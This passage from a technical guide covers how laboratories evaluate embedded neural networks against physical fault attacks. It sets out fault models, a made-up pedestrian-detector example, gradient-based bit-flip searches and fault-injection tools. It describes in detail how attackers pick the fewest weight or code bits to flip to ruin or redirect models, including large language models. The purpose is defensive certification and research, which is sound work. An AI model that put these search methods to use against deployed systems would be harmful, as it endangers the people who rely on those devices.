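How a network fails can depend on its inference library, the ready-made code that carries out its calculations. In *Fault Injection on Embedded Neural Networks*, Gaine, Moëllic and colleagues (2023) made a microcontroller exit the first layer's loop too early while it sorted pictures of clothes. With the library NNoM, the chip repeated its answer for the previous picture, because the old results were still in memory. When they simulated a similar fault with another library, CMSIS-NN, the network answered "T-shirt" for 98 of 100 pictures.

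Results also carry over poorly between chips. In *Electromagnetic fault injection* (2014), pulses forced bits to 1 while a microcontroller loaded values from Flash but had no such effect on transfers from SRAM. Breier and colleagues, however, corrupted a separate SRAM chip. According to *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026), fault rates from FPGAs, reconfigurable chips that engineers use for prototypes, also don't translate directly to a finished accelerator.

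A memory setting can also matter, and the protection it gives can change over time. *GPUThor* (2026) reports that error correction had been enough to stop the earlier Rowhammer attacks on graphics cards. The paper's new attack works on four Nvidia workstation cards with error correction switched on, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. A claim that relies on this setting needs a date, because it could have been sound in early 2026 and wrong by the autumn.

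An evaluator can identify the exact model, number format, compiler and library by recording one cryptographic hash of the finished program file, including the weights. The evaluator needs to record the chip's revision, the memory that holds the weights and the relevant settings separately. If any of these changes, the provider has to justify applying the old result to the changed system.

### What the attacker wants

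Most of the physical attacks that Hommes and colleagues survey are meant to reduce a network's overall accuracy, not to produce a particular wrong answer. In a safety-critical device this is often not the worst outcome, because people soon notice a network that gives nonsense on every input. Even so, the first wrong answer may injure somebody.

A chosen wrong output can be harder to notice. The attacker may force one answer for every input or change the answer only for certain inputs. Some answers are much easier to force than others. In one network that Chen and colleagues tested, 8,543 of the 9,585 ruinous code bits biased the network towards the same one of ten types of clothing, and none biased it towards T-shirts. An evaluator therefore needs to know which answers are dangerous before counting dangerous bits.

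An attacker with access to the supply chain can also plant a hidden behaviour that only a fault triggers, as Hommes and colleagues did. The network still passes ordinary accuracy tests. A claim that assumes an honest supply chain should include that assumption explicitly.

Copying the model doesn't injure anyone directly, but it helps an attacker choose the most damaging bits to flip or inputs to supply, so the provider can't treat the theft as a purely commercial loss.

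Finally, an attacker may want to stop the device. Breier and colleagues set this goal aside because cutting the power is usually simpler. The safety risk depends on whether the device has a safe state. A driver can still brake if a driver-assistance system stops, but a patient may depend on an infusion pump. This affects how a laboratory counts its results. Hommes and colleagues count a chip reset as a failed attempt, which is right for their purpose, but resetting the pump could be a successful attack.

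### What a fault can change

A fault model for a neural network should state the kind of fault, its location, how many bits it affects and how long it lasts. *Switching Off your Device Does Not Protect Against Fault Attacks* (Grandamme, Tissot and colleagues, 2024) defines the bit-set, which forces a bit to 1, the bit-reset, which forces it to 0, and the bit-flip, which inverts it. A disturbance can also make the processor skip an instruction or corrupt an intermediate value, such as a neuron's output, while the stored weights remain correct.

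The bit faults have different effects on the top bit of an 8-bit weight, which is worth -128:

| Fault in the top bit | Weight 20 (00010100) | Weight -20 (11101100) |
|---|---|---|
| Bit-set | becomes -108 | stays -20 |
| Bit-reset | stays 20 | becomes 108 |
| Bit-flip | becomes -108 | becomes 108 |

If a network has about as many negative weights as positive ones, bit-sets can't change about half of the top bits. A simulation that assumes bit-flips will therefore target some bits that an attacker limited to bit-sets can't change, and will overstate the damage.

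An attacker has to repeat a transient fault to affect the next inference, whereas a lasting fault stays in memory until something overwrites it. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026), a study of a processor security design, calls lasting faults "persistent", while other authors call them "permanent".

Laser faults in Flash were long known mainly as transient bit-sets. *Single-bit Laser Fault Model in NOR Flash Memories* reports such faults in chips from two manufacturers and found that they left the stored data unchanged. But Dutertre, Silva Lima and colleagues (2023), in *Tampering with the flash memory of microcontrollers*, caused lasting bit-sets while the chip was reading, and Grandamme and colleagues caused them with the power off. Whether the laser sets or resets bits depends on the manufacturer's convention, because a chip that reads a charged cell as 1 instead of 0 would suffer bit-resets.

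Whether a laser sets or resets a bit in SRAM depends on where it lands. Roscian, Sarafianos and colleagues (2013), in *Fault Model Analysis of Laser-Induced Faults in SRAM Memory Cells*, scanned a memory cell and found places that gave bit-sets and others that gave bit-resets, but none that gave both. An attacker who knows the stored bit can aim at the place that flips it, so the evaluator should assume bit-flips against such an attacker. The cell they scanned was large, at 9 by 4 micrometres, and a laser spot may cover several cells on a newer chip.

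DRAM also limits which bits an attacker can flip. Each vulnerable cell flips in only one direction, according to *SoK: Rowhammer on Commodity Operating Systems* (2022). *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) shows that the positions that flip in a given direction also depend on which neighbouring row the program accesses. Chen and colleagues found 17,366 flippable bits in 256 megabytes, or about one in 124,000, and roughly half of them flipped from 0 to 1.

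The table matches fault models to memories and chips, including RRAM, a newer alternative to Flash. The survey *Understanding the Security Landscape of Embedded Non-Volatile Memories* (2025) reports that RRAM cells are much more vulnerable in the high-resistance state.

| Where | Disturbance | Fault model | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microcontroller Flash, during reads | Laser | Bit-set | Usually transient, sometimes lasting |
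| Microcontroller Flash, power off | Laser | Bit-set | Lasting |
| SRAM in microcontrollers and accelerators | Laser | Bit-set or bit-reset, depending on position | Until overwritten or power-off |
| Separate SRAM chip | Electromagnetic pulse | Many wrong bytes at once | Until overwritten or power-off |
| DRAM in larger computers | Rowhammer | One fixed direction per cell | Until overwritten or power-off |
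| RRAM | Laser or electromagnetic pulse | Mainly cells in the high-resistance state | Transient |
| Processor | Glitch, electromagnetic pulse or laser | Instruction skip or corrupted intermediate value | Usually one inference |

An evaluator can use the table to list candidates, but only measurements on the actual chip can show which apply.

### Access, knowledge and the fault budget

An attacker's access determines which of these faults they can cause. Some attackers can only run software on the device, others can hold a probe near the chip, and others can take the device away and open it. The claim should also cover when they have access, because tamper sensors need power and won't react to the attack by Grandamme and colleagues on a switched-off chip. In that attack, the attacker also doesn't have to time the laser to the program, which is difficult.

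The Bit-Flip Attack of Rakin and colleagues requires the attacker to know the network's exact weights. Chen and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows only the network's structure, which is often public. They trained ten networks of that structure on made-up data and looked for code bits that ruined all of them when flipped. About 70% of these bits also ruined the victim network, compared with 2% of randomly chosen bits. On a real computer with DRAM, the attack needed 1.4 flips on average.

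Their attacker knew less than Rakin's but needed fewer faults, because the faults hit the program code instead of the weights. Even a test that gives the attacker perfect knowledge of the weights can therefore miss the worst case.

The fault budget is the largest number of faults the attacker may cause. Dumont and colleagues express it as

HD(W, W') ≤ S

where W is the original set of weight bits, W' is the faulted set, HD counts the bits in which they differ, and S is the budget. They chose S = 20 for a network with 4,960 weight bits. The original Bit-Flip Attack has no such limit and continues until the network is guessing. Hector and colleagues object that real attackers can cause only a limited number of faults, and recommend a fixed budget or at least several graded targets.

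A fault budget should state the number of faults, the period over which they count and the places where they can occur together. Twenty lasting faults can build up over weeks, but twenty transient ones may have to occur within a single inference and again in the next. The equipment also limits which faults an attacker can combine. With one laser spot, Dumont and colleagues could reach only a quarter of the weights during an inference, and with two spots, half of them.

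Evaluators usually assume an attacker with worst-case knowledge and access, as Dumont and colleagues did. A device that withstands this attacker also withstands anyone who can cause the same faults but knows less. The assumption saves money, since the laboratory doesn't spend weeks reconstructing weights that the provider could hand over. It also allows for secrets that leak during the fifteen years a car may be on the road.

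Chen and colleagues consider full knowledge of the weights unrealistic, because companies guard them closely. A provider could reasonably object to failing a test because of an attack that nobody outside the company could prepare. The evaluator can meet this objection by assuming full knowledge when searching for damaging faults, then including the difficulty of obtaining it when rating the attacker's effort. The evaluator can't treat the fault budget the same way, because with no limit on faults, they could overwrite the entire memory and every network would fail.

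### An invented example: a pedestrian detector

The following system and its figures are invented. A car's emergency braking system has a camera that takes 20 pictures a second. A neural network labels each picture "pedestrian" or "clear". Its 16,384 8-bit weights are stored in a microcontroller's flash memory. The car brakes if at least three of the last five pictures are labelled "pedestrian".

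The safety team starts from two hazards: the car fails to brake for a pedestrian, or it brakes hard for no reason and another car hits it from behind. Either can result from wrong labels, which a few wrong weight bits may be enough to cause. The team then considers what access an attacker would have. It excludes transient laser faults because nobody can operate a laser bench in a moving car. It keeps lasting bit-sets in Flash because someone could tamper with a unit before selling it as a used part. The microcontroller has no DRAM, which rules out Rowhammer. A small glitching device hidden on the power supply could cause instruction skips, and the team writes a separate claim for those.

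Average accuracy would be a poor measure here. Suppose the test set has 10,000 pictures, of which 200 show a pedestrian. Without a fault, the network misses 10 pedestrians and raises 90 false alarms, so its accuracy is 99%. An attacker then makes it output "clear" for every picture. It now misses all 200 pedestrians but raises no false alarms, so its accuracy is 98%. A criterion that allowed a loss of two percentage points would still accept the network.

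The evaluator should at least count missed pedestrians separately. Even that doesn't show whether the car brakes, because the system combines several pictures. The network misses 5% of pedestrian pictures without a fault. If these misses were independent, the chance of missing at least three out of five would be

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

or about one in 860. In reality, a pedestrian in dark clothes looks much the same a twentieth of a second later, so the misses tend to come together. A lasting fault makes this far worse, because the network processes every picture with the same wrong weight.

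Repeated pictures help against transient faults. During a two-second approach, the camera takes 40 pictures, and the attacker has to spoil at least three in every five, or 24 in total. If spoiling one picture takes five bit-sets, the attacker needs 120 successful faults instead of five.

Whether a fallback channel helps depends on how the designers connect it. Suppose the car also has a radar that would, on its own, make it brake in 80% of approaches. If either sensor can trigger the brakes, the car still brakes in 80% of approaches when a fault blinds the camera network. If the designers require both sensors to agree, to avoid needless braking, the same fault disables automatic braking completely. The fault has the same effect if the radar takes over only when the camera reports a failure, because a network with a wrong weight can keep outputting "clear" without reporting an error. If both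 signals pass through the same microcontroller, one fault there might disable both.

The team therefore sets its acceptance criterion for the whole braking system:

> An attacker with full knowledge of the model can choose up to three lasting bit-sets in the weights of the specified target. With these faults, the car still brakes in time in all 300 test approaches where it does so without a fault, and it never brakes hard without cause in ten hours of recorded traffic.

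The test uses 300 approaches because, if a fault made the car fail in 1% of such approaches, the car would have only about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing them all. A pass is therefore good evidence that the fault tested causes failure in less than 1% of approaches, provided that the 300 resemble real traffic. The manufacturer and the regulator, not the laboratory, should decide whether 1% is acceptable. They can't justify a higher figure by arguing that attacks are rare, because the claim is about what happens after an attack has changed the bits.

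The network has 131,072 weight bits. If about half of them are 0, there are some 65,000 ways to change a single bit from 0 to 1, few enough to simulate them all. There are about 47 trillion ways to change three bits, so the laboratory can refute the claim with one counterexample but can't confirm it by trying every case.

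## Searching in simulation for the most damaging faults

For the invented pedestrian detector, a laboratory could simulate every single-bit fault. If one computer needs a tenth of a second to run a faulted copy of the network on a few hundred pictures, it could test all 65,000 possible bit-sets in less than two hours. Testing all the pairs would take it about seven years, but a thousand processors could finish them in a weekend. The acceptance criterion allows three faults, however, and testing all the triples would take the same thousand processors about 150 years. The evaluator therefore has to search by testing a tiny, well-chosen share of the combinations.

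### The search as an optimisation problem

A search needs a score that shows whether one set of faults is worse than another. Accuracy is a poor guide because most small changes to a weight alter no answers, so it doesn't show what to try next. Search methods usually use the loss instead, which is the measure of error that training is designed to reduce. For a classifier, this is normally the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. If a picture shows a pedestrian and the network gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1, rising to about 4.6 if the probability falls to 0.01.

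Dumont and colleagues write the evaluator's task as

maximise L(M(x₁; W'), y₁) + ... + L(M(x_N; W'), y_N) over W'

subject to HD(W', W) ≤ S

Here M(x; W') is the faulted network's output for an input x, y is the correct label, L is the loss and N is the number of sample inputs. The second line is the fault budget from the claim. Finding an exact solution is impractical except in very small cases, for the same reason that trying every triple is impractical.

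### The Bit-Flip Attack

The Bit-Flip Attack of Rakin and colleagues uses gradients to search for a good approximate solution. A weight's gradient is the slope of the loss, or how much the loss would rise if the weight increased by one step. The attack uses gradients to raise the loss, the opposite of what training does. The method is fast because one backward pass through the network gives the gradients of all the weights.

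The gradient of a bit follows from that of its weight. If g is the slope per step of an 8-bit weight, changing bit number i from 0 to 1 should change the loss by roughly

2^i × g for bits 0 to 6, and -128 × g for the top bit

Suppose a weight of 5 (00000101) has g = -0.02, so that the loss rises as the weight falls. Setting the top bit lowers the weight by 128, for a predicted rise in the loss of 128 × 0.02 = 2.56. If g were +0.03, setting the top bit should reduce the loss by 3.84, so the search would instead select the next bit. Setting that bit raises the weight by 64, for a predicted rise in the loss of 64 × 0.03 = 1.92.

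The attack then works in rounds:

1. Run the network on a sample of pictures, typically 128 or 256, and compute the gradient of every weight bit.
2. In each layer, take the bit with the largest predicted rise. Flip it, measure the actual loss, and flip it back.
3. Compare the layers and permanently flip the bit that gave the highest loss.
4. Start again with the damaged network, until its accuracy has fallen to the chosen level.

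A network with 20 layers needs 20 trial flips per round. Finding the 13 flips that ruined ResNet-18 therefore took a few hundred trials, although there are some 10^94 possible combinations. The attack doesn't need labelled pictures, because Rakin and colleagues measure the loss against the undamaged network's answers.

Using gradients makes the search faster but less accurate. A gradient is the slope of the loss at the weight's current value, but flipping the top bit moves the weight across half its range, where the slope may be quite different. Step 2 corrects for this by measuring the actual loss, but only for one bit per layer. The search is also greedy, taking the most damaging single flip in each round, so it can miss two flips that do little harm separately but a great deal together.

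### How much the result varies from run to run

Papers on protections often report the number of flips that a search needs as a measure of robustness. Hector and colleagues examined how stable that number is. They trained two image classifier architectures, ResNet-20 and VGG-11, with five random seeds each on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes. They attacked each of the resulting networks five times, using a different sample of 256 pictures each time, which gave 25 attacks per architecture.

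Like Rakin and colleagues, they continued each attack until accuracy fell below 11%, close to the 10% that guessing achieves. They also recorded how many flips less extreme goals required. The table gives the lowest and highest of the five networks' mean flip counts.

| Accuracy falls below | ResNet-20 | VGG-11 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.6 to 3.6 | 3.0 to 4.0 |
| 50% | 2.4 to 6.6 | 6.6 to 9.0 |
| 25% | 3.6 to 12.4 | 13.2 to 19.6 |
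| 11% | 7.0 to 27.4 | 42.6 to 113.2 |

At the 11% goal, the sample of pictures alone can greatly change the number of flips needed. The VGG-11 network with a mean of 113.2 flips had a standard deviation of 52, so two attacks on the same network could easily differ by fifty flips. At the 25% goal, it needed a mean of 19.6 flips, with a standard deviation of 3.8. More than four-fifths of the flips were therefore needed to lower accuracy from 25% to 11%, when the network was already useless. Hector and colleagues reasonably ask why an attacker would make those extra flips.

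Differences between seeds remain with a less extreme goal. At the 25% goal, the toughest ResNet-20 needed more than three times as many flips as the weakest, and the standard deviations were about one flip or less for four of the five networks. One of the five was more fragile than the others at every goal, although its accuracy before the attack did not indicate this.

Hector and colleagues also found this variability in the published literature. In a 2020 paper on protections, He, Rakin and colleagues attacked the same VGG-11 network in two experiments, which needed a mean of 56.6 and 16.4 flips. A protection that raised the count to 50 would seem to triple the number of flips needed if compared with the second figure, but to make the network easier to attack if compared with the first. When Hector and colleagues ran the original code, they got a mean close to 56.

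He and colleagues had also released a VGG-11 network so that others could reproduce their work, and it needed only about 10 flips. Each layer had one weight with a size of about 3, and the rest were close to zero. Quantisation scales a layer by its largest weight, so one step was worth 3/127, or about 0.024, and flipping the top bit moved any weight in the layer by about 3. If the largest weight had been 0.3, the same flip would have moved a weight by only 0.3. An evaluator can check for such outliers in a few minutes before starting a search.

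### When the search favours the wrong layer

In ResNet-20 and VGG-11, the attack concentrated on the early layers. The first layer of VGG-11 received 22% of the flips. These caused 51% of the damage, because every later layer processes an early error and often magnifies it. Both networks are convolutional, which means their layers slide small filters across the picture. Many microcontrollers instead run fully connected networks, in which each neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer. Hector and colleagues were the first to study how the attack behaves on these networks.

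Their four-layer, fully connected network classified handwritten digits. Its resistance to the attack depended heavily on the learning rate, a training setting that controls how far the weights move at each step. Changing the rate from 0.01 to 0.1 changed the number of flips needed to reach the 11% goal by about 45. At the lower rate, the attack put all its flips in the last layer, where the gradients were largest.

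Hector and colleagues then added one convolutional layer at the front. The standard attack still made nearly all its flips in the last layer. But when they restricted the search to the new first layer, it needed over 50 fewer flips to bring accuracy down to 20%. The standard search could have selected those same bits but didn't, because it compares flips one at a time and the early flips were effective only in combination. An evaluator who ran only the standard attack would have greatly overestimated this network's robustness.

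The restriction doesn't always improve the attack. On the purely fully connected network, the restricted version needed about 40 more flips than the standard attack to reach the 50% goal. Evaluators can't know in advance which version will be stronger, so they have to run both.

### What to report about a search

As well as a fixed budget or graded goals, Hector and colleagues recommend a full account of the training settings and both standard and localised attacks. They also conclude that a single network and a single sample of pictures are not enough. For a certification laboratory, this comes down to a short list:

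- the damage after each fault up to the budget, not just the number of faults needed to reach one goal
- the result for every sample of pictures, with the worst one decisive
- every search method tried, including versions restricted to a single layer
- the seed and training settings of each network tested

Certification should be based on the search run that finds the most damaging faults, because an attacker can repeat the search as often as they like and keep the most harmful result. The mean across runs is more appropriate when researchers compare two protections.

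A certificate covers one network with fixed weights, so attacking four others trained from different random seeds gives the laboratory no direct evidence about the one in the product. It does help the laboratory estimate how much the result might change when the provider retrains, and so decide whether a later update needs a full new search. A provider who advertises a training method as protective needs to test several seeds to show that the benefit exceeds ordinary variation between them.

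### Fitting the search to the attacker and the hazard

The original Bit-Flip Attack assumes an attacker who can flip any weight bit in either direction, which few real attackers can do. Dumont and colleagues therefore adapted it to the transient bit-sets that their laser causes in Flash. The chip they studied reads 32 bits, or four 8-bit weights, at a time. A laser spot held in one place therefore hits the same bit of every fourth weight, such as the top bit of the first, fifth and ninth weights.

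Their Bit-Set Constrained Attack builds these limits into the search. For each of 32 laser positions, it ranks the bits by gradient as before, then excludes those that are already 1 or that the spot can't reach. It sets the highest-ranked remaining bit, keeps that fault and repeats until it has used up the budget. After searching all the positions, it selects the set of faults that gives the lowest accuracy on separate test data.

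On a digit classifier with 620 weights, the search pointed to the top bits of the second of the four weights. Setting five of these bits to 1 reduced accuracy from 92% to 39%, and setting ten reduced it to 25%. Further faults did no more harm. Laser tests on the chip closely matched the simulation. Even with these constraints, the evaluator could not have tried every combination of faults. Each position reaches 155 bits, and if half of them are 0, there are about 10^18 ways to choose twenty of those to set.

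Other injection methods need other filters. *DeepHammer* (2020), an attack by Yao, Rakin and Fan on computers with DRAM, first records which cells of the memory chip can flip and in which direction. Its search then skips every weight bit that it can't place on a suitable cell. The search has to apply this filter while it is choosing bits. Abumandour and colleagues simulated DRAM with few flippable cells and ran the standard attack, choosing the bits first and discarding the impossible ones afterwards. So few flips survived that the attack never reduced the accuracy of any of their six networks to chance level. An evaluator who worked in that order would wrongly conclude that the device was robust, when the attack was just badly planned.

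The score needs adapting as well, because an ordinary search maximises the average loss, which may have little to do with the hazard. Only 2% of the pedestrian detector's test pictures show a pedestrian, so a random sample of 256 would contain about five. The search would then mostly favour faults that cause false alarms. The evaluator should use a sample filled with pictures of pedestrians to search for faults that hide them, and search for false alarms separately.

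A search with a specific goal can also need far fewer bit flips. In *T-BFA* (2020), Rakin, He and colleagues forced a classifier to give one chosen answer for every input. With ten equally common classes, this reduces accuracy to 10%, the same as guessing. The targeted attack took about a seventh of the flips that the untargeted attack needed to reach that accuracy. An evaluator interested only in average accuracy therefore still has a reason to run the targeted version.

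Even a well-chosen loss measures only the network's output. A set of faults that causes more missed pictures won't necessarily make the car fail to brake, because the misses have to fall close together to do that. The practical solution is to use the search to produce a shortlist, perhaps a few hundred sets of three faults, and run each set through the 300 simulated approaches in the acceptance criterion.

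### Stronger searches and larger models

Since 2025, researchers have found several ways to beat the original search, and one of them hardly searches at all. Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, start from the standard approximation for how the loss changes when a weight w changes by d:

change in loss ≈ g × d + ½ × h × d²

The Bit-Flip Attack uses the slope in the first term. Training stops roughly where the slopes vanish, so the second term matters more in a well-trained network. In that term, h is the curvature, or how quickly the slope changes. In floating-point formats, flipping the sign bit turns w into -w, so the weight changes by d = -2w and the loss changes by about 2hw². If h is similar throughout a layer, flipping the largest weights does the most damage. Galil and colleagues flip the largest weights in the first ten layers,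 with at most one flip per filter. A second version refines the choice with one forward and one backward pass on random input.

They compared the methods on 8-bit image classifiers. The one-pass version cut VGG-11's accuracy by 99.8% with two flips, whereas the Bit-Flip Attack needed 17 for almost the same damage. On ResNet-50, one flip did what took the Bit-Flip Attack five. (Rakin and colleagues had themselves reported a median of 11 for that network, which is another reason not to put much trust in a single count.)

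An evaluator should apply this shortcut to a microcontroller with care, because in two's complement, flipping the top bit moves every weight by 128 steps, regardless of the weight's size. The argument for choosing the largest weights therefore no longer holds in the same way, and the evaluator would have to recompute d for each bit in the chip's number format.

Other methods address the limits of greedy search. *Flipping Minds by Flipping Bits* (2026) uses a genetic algorithm, which starts with many sets of bits, combines the most damaging ones, makes random changes and repeats. Because it scores whole sets, it can find bits that are only harmful together. *BitHydra* (2025) treats the choice of bits as an integer programme, a standard type of optimisation problem with yes-or-no decisions. It is designed to make a language model produce extremely long answers, and it needs far fewer flips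 than a method that picks the weights with the largest gradients. Fixed budgets are also becoming more common. For example, the search in *Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* (2026) stops when it reaches its permitted number of flips.

Much of this work concerns language models with billions of weights, far too large for a microcontroller. It still matters to an evaluator of small networks because it shows that a model can seem robust in one test and fail in the next. Almalky and colleagues flipped 500 sign bits in Qwen-1.8B, which has 1.8 billion weights, and its accuracy at judging whether film reviews were positive stayed at 94%. They concluded that such models tolerate these attacks fairly well. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025), in *SBFA*, then reduced the same model's accuracy to zero with a single flip, and found more than 70 bits that were each enough to ruin it.

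The search multiplies each weight's gradient by the largest change one bit flip could make while keeping the weight within its layer's normal range. It then tests the 100 highest-scoring bits in the whole model, whereas the Bit-Flip Attack tests one per layer. The range limit was meant to make the fault harder to detect, but it also improved the search. Without the limit, the standard attack drove some weights to such extreme values that the calculation crashed after four flips, with accuracy still at 73%. The same attack with the limit reduced accuracy to 1% in 13 flips.

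Guo and colleagues also show that the choice of what to search can matter as much as the search method. In the 8-bit version of Gemma3-12B, they found no single bit flip among the quantised weights that reduced the model to guessing. They did find one when they extended the search to the model's numbers that the software keeps in a 16-bit floating-point format.

The same problem affects networks small enough for a microcontroller. Abumandour and colleagues tested two of these, a picture classifier with 78,000 parameters and a speech recogniser with 23,000, along with two larger networks. The Bit-Flip Attack needed between 6 and 19 carefully chosen flips to reduce the networks' accuracy to the level of guessing. Random flips confined to the 32-bit values, mainly the biases, needed a median of only 2 to 4 in the runs that succeeded. The search should therefore cover every number the device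 stores for the network, not just its weights.

No search method is best in every case. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (Wang, Larson and colleagues, 2026) compared five on three language models with 8-bit weights: the Bit-Flip Attack's search, both versions of the method by Galil and colleagues, an evolutionary search called AttentionBreaker, and a method that looks for weights linked to unusually large activations. Each method selected 64 bits per model, and Wang and colleagues flipped them one at a time. The table shows how many of the 64 flips reduced the model's accuracy on exam questions by at least a tenth.

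| Search method | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-Flip Attack | 4 | 5 | 45 |
| AttentionBreaker | 64 | 0 | 63 |
| Large activations | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Largest early weights | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Largest early weights, one pass | 12 | 0 | 13 |

AttentionBreaker looks like the obvious choice on two of the models but finds nothing on the third, Gemma-2-2B, where only the oldest method succeeds. A laboratory that had used any of the other four methods would have reported that Gemma-2-2B withstands single flips. The poor results for the largest early weights may be partly due to the number format, since Wang and colleagues used two's complement.

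On Llama-2-7B, at least 14 of the candidate bits from the Bit-Flip Attack made the model give the same answer to more than half of the questions, yet reduced its accuracy by less than a tenth. An equivalent fault in a pedestrian detector could be the most dangerous of all, but a search that ranked faults by lost accuracy would put it near the bottom.

Computing time is a weak reason for running only one method. Guo and colleagues searched a model with 14 billion weights, nearly a million times as many as the pedestrian detector has, in 18 minutes on one graphics processor.

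### Why a failed search doesn't prove robustness

If a search finds no three bit-sets that stop the car from braking, that alone doesn't show that none exist, because the search may have been too weak to find them.

Many protections against adversarial inputs passed their inventors' own tests but failed when other people attacked them. Hector and colleagues warn that the same could happen in research on weight faults, as do Dumont and colleagues. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that some of the protections against adversarial inputs had only made the gradients useless to an attacker. The harmful inputs still existed, and attacks that worked around the gradients found them.

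Gradients can mislead a search for bit faults in the same way. Suppose a neuron's total is -200 for every picture in the sample, so ReLU sets its output to zero. Slightly changing any of its weights leaves the output at zero, so the weights' gradients are all zero and the search ranks them last. But if a fault sets the second-highest bit of a weight of 20, the weight becomes 84. With an input of 10, the total rises by 640 to 440, and after division by 16 the neuron outputs 27 instead of 0. A training method that produced many such neurons would make a network look robust to the Bit-Flip Attack without necessarily making it robust.

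Some existing protections appear to have been fitted too closely to one attack. *T-BFA* tested a targeted attack on two training methods that researchers had proposed against the untargeted Bit-Flip Attack. The first groups the weights into clusters, and the second reduces each weight to a single bit. The targeted attack needed about twice as many flips against the first and about five times as many against the second, but it still succeeded more than 97% of the time with a few dozen flips at most.

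A laboratory can at least test its search on problems with known answers. For the pedestrian detector, it can simulate all 65,000 single bit-sets and check whether the search finds the worst one. It can do the same for all pairs within a small layer. If the search misses the worst pair there, its failure to find a harmful triple in the whole network is very weak evidence that none exists. If it succeeds every time, the laboratory has some reason to trust it with three faults, but proving that no harmful triple exists would take formal verification.

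The report should also give the date and version of each search method, because a later method may find damaging faults that earlier ones missed. Running a new search on a stored model takes only hours, so a certification body could reasonably require one each time the certificate is renewed.

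## What fault-injection tools cover and what they miss

The searches described so far change bits in a copy of the network on an ordinary computer. A laboratory can write its own code for this or use a fault-injection tool, a program that inserts a fault into a running network and records whether the answer changes. Reliability engineers wrote most of these tools to study radiation and wear, so the tools usually pick faults at random. A security evaluator can still use them, but needs to know which faults each tool can represent and how far to trust a low failure percentage.

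### Where a tool inserts the fault

Developers train a neural network in a framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow. A compiler then translates it into machine instructions, which run on a processor or an accelerator (a chip with special circuits for neural networks). A tool can insert faults at any of these stages, or a laboratory can disturb the finished chip.

PyTorchFI and TensorFI2 work inside PyTorch and TensorFlow. They change a weight or a neuron's output, and usually report the share of faults that changed the network's answer. These tools don't model the chip, so developers can use them before the hardware exists, as Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026) point out in *TreeFI*. Upkeep is a concern. When the software index Ecosyste.ms last checked PyTorchFI in February 2025, its code had not changed since July 2024.

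Agarwal, Chan and Pattabiraman (2022) built LLTFI to insert faults at a lower level, in individual instructions. LLTFI first converts a model from any common framework into LLVM's intermediate representation, a low-level language that many compilers use on the way to machine code. Sadati, Chan and colleagues (2025) built DLAFI, which uses the same compiler technology to imitate permanent faults in an accelerator, such as a worn-out multiplier.

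Other tools simulate the hardware design itself, including the value in each register (a small store inside the chip) at each clock tick. This is accurate but slow. *ENFOR-SA* (Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) reports that simulating one layer of the image classifier ResNet-50 on a complete chip design took an hour and 16 minutes. The paper's tool cut this to six seconds by simulating only the grid of multipliers where the fault occurs and running the rest of the network in PyTorch. Over whole test campaigns, the tool took 6% longer on average than injecting faults in software alone. The paper reports a corresponding figure of 68% for LLTFI.

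HDFIT, an older open-source tool, can simulate faults in the same designs and also in individual logic gates. It adds code to every assignment in the hardware description and takes about twice as long as ENFOR-SA. Tonetto and colleagues gave both tools the same faults and got identical results.

Tests on the physical chip take many trials. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* used about 16,000 electromagnetic pulses to find where and how the accelerator was sensitive, then another 1,536 at the chosen spots.

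| Level | Tool | What it changes | Speed | Latest paper or code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | PyTorchFI | Weights and neuron outputs | Software speed | Code from July 2024, as of February 2025 |
| Framework | TensorFI2 | Weights and neuron outputs | Software speed | Modified copy from 2024 |
| Compiled program | LLTFI | Instructions in intermediate code | 68% average overhead | Paper from 2022, code public |
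| Compiled program | DLAFI | Permanent faults in a multiplier grid | Close to software speed | Paper from 2025, code public |
| Hardware design | ENFOR-SA | Registers and control signals in a multiplier grid | 6% slower than software | Paper and code from 2026 |
| Hardware design | HDFIT | Registers or logic gates | About half the speed of ENFOR-SA | Papers from 2023, code public |
| Physical chip | Laser or pulse bench | Whatever the disturbance reaches | Thousands of trials per device | Depends on the laboratory |

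Public code may not be maintained, and only ENFOR-SA, of the software in the table, has a date in 2026. A laboratory that relies on an older tool should archive it with the matching version of the framework. It should also keep a few faults with known results and inject them again whenever the set-up changes.

### Why the level affects the result

Tonetto and colleagues injected faults into the same ten 8-bit image classifiers in software and in simulated hardware. On average, 2.98% of the software faults changed the network's answer, compared with 0.55% of the hardware faults. This is partly because circuits often mask faults. For example, if a weight is wrong for one clock tick and the multiplier multiplies it by zero, the error disappears.

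LLTFI's developers found a similar gap. Udit's *Resilience Assessment of ML Models under Hardware Faults* reports that TensorFI, a framework-level tool, underestimated reliability by a factor of 3.5 compared with LLTFI.

An evaluator can't correct for this by dividing software results by five, because the gap between software and hardware results varies by model. In software, the small image classifier DeiT-T looked nearly four times as vulnerable as another one, MobileNetV2 (9.95% against 2.67%). In the hardware simulation, DeiT-T was slightly less vulnerable (0.91% against 1.00%). A provider who chose between them on software results would have picked the slightly more vulnerable model, at least on this accelerator.

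The software figure is also not a safe overestimate for security purposes, because an attacker can look for the faults that the circuit doesn't mask. Some hardware faults also corrupt more results than a single software bit-flip can. In the grid that Tonetto and colleagues simulated, each multiplier passes a control signal to the one below. A fault in that signal corrupts the column's results from that point down, so the upper rows are the most critical.

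These comparisons concern brief faults inside the arithmetic circuits. If a weight in memory is wrong, however, the chip uses the wrong value every time it reads that weight. A framework-level tool can reproduce this exactly if it uses the chip's integer format, which probably helps explain why the simulations by Dumont and colleagues matched their laser tests so closely. For the invented pedestrian detector, a framework-level tool is therefore adequate for the claim about lasting bit-sets in Flash, but the separate claim about instruction skips needs a tool that works on the compiled program.

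### Estimating a failure rate from a sample

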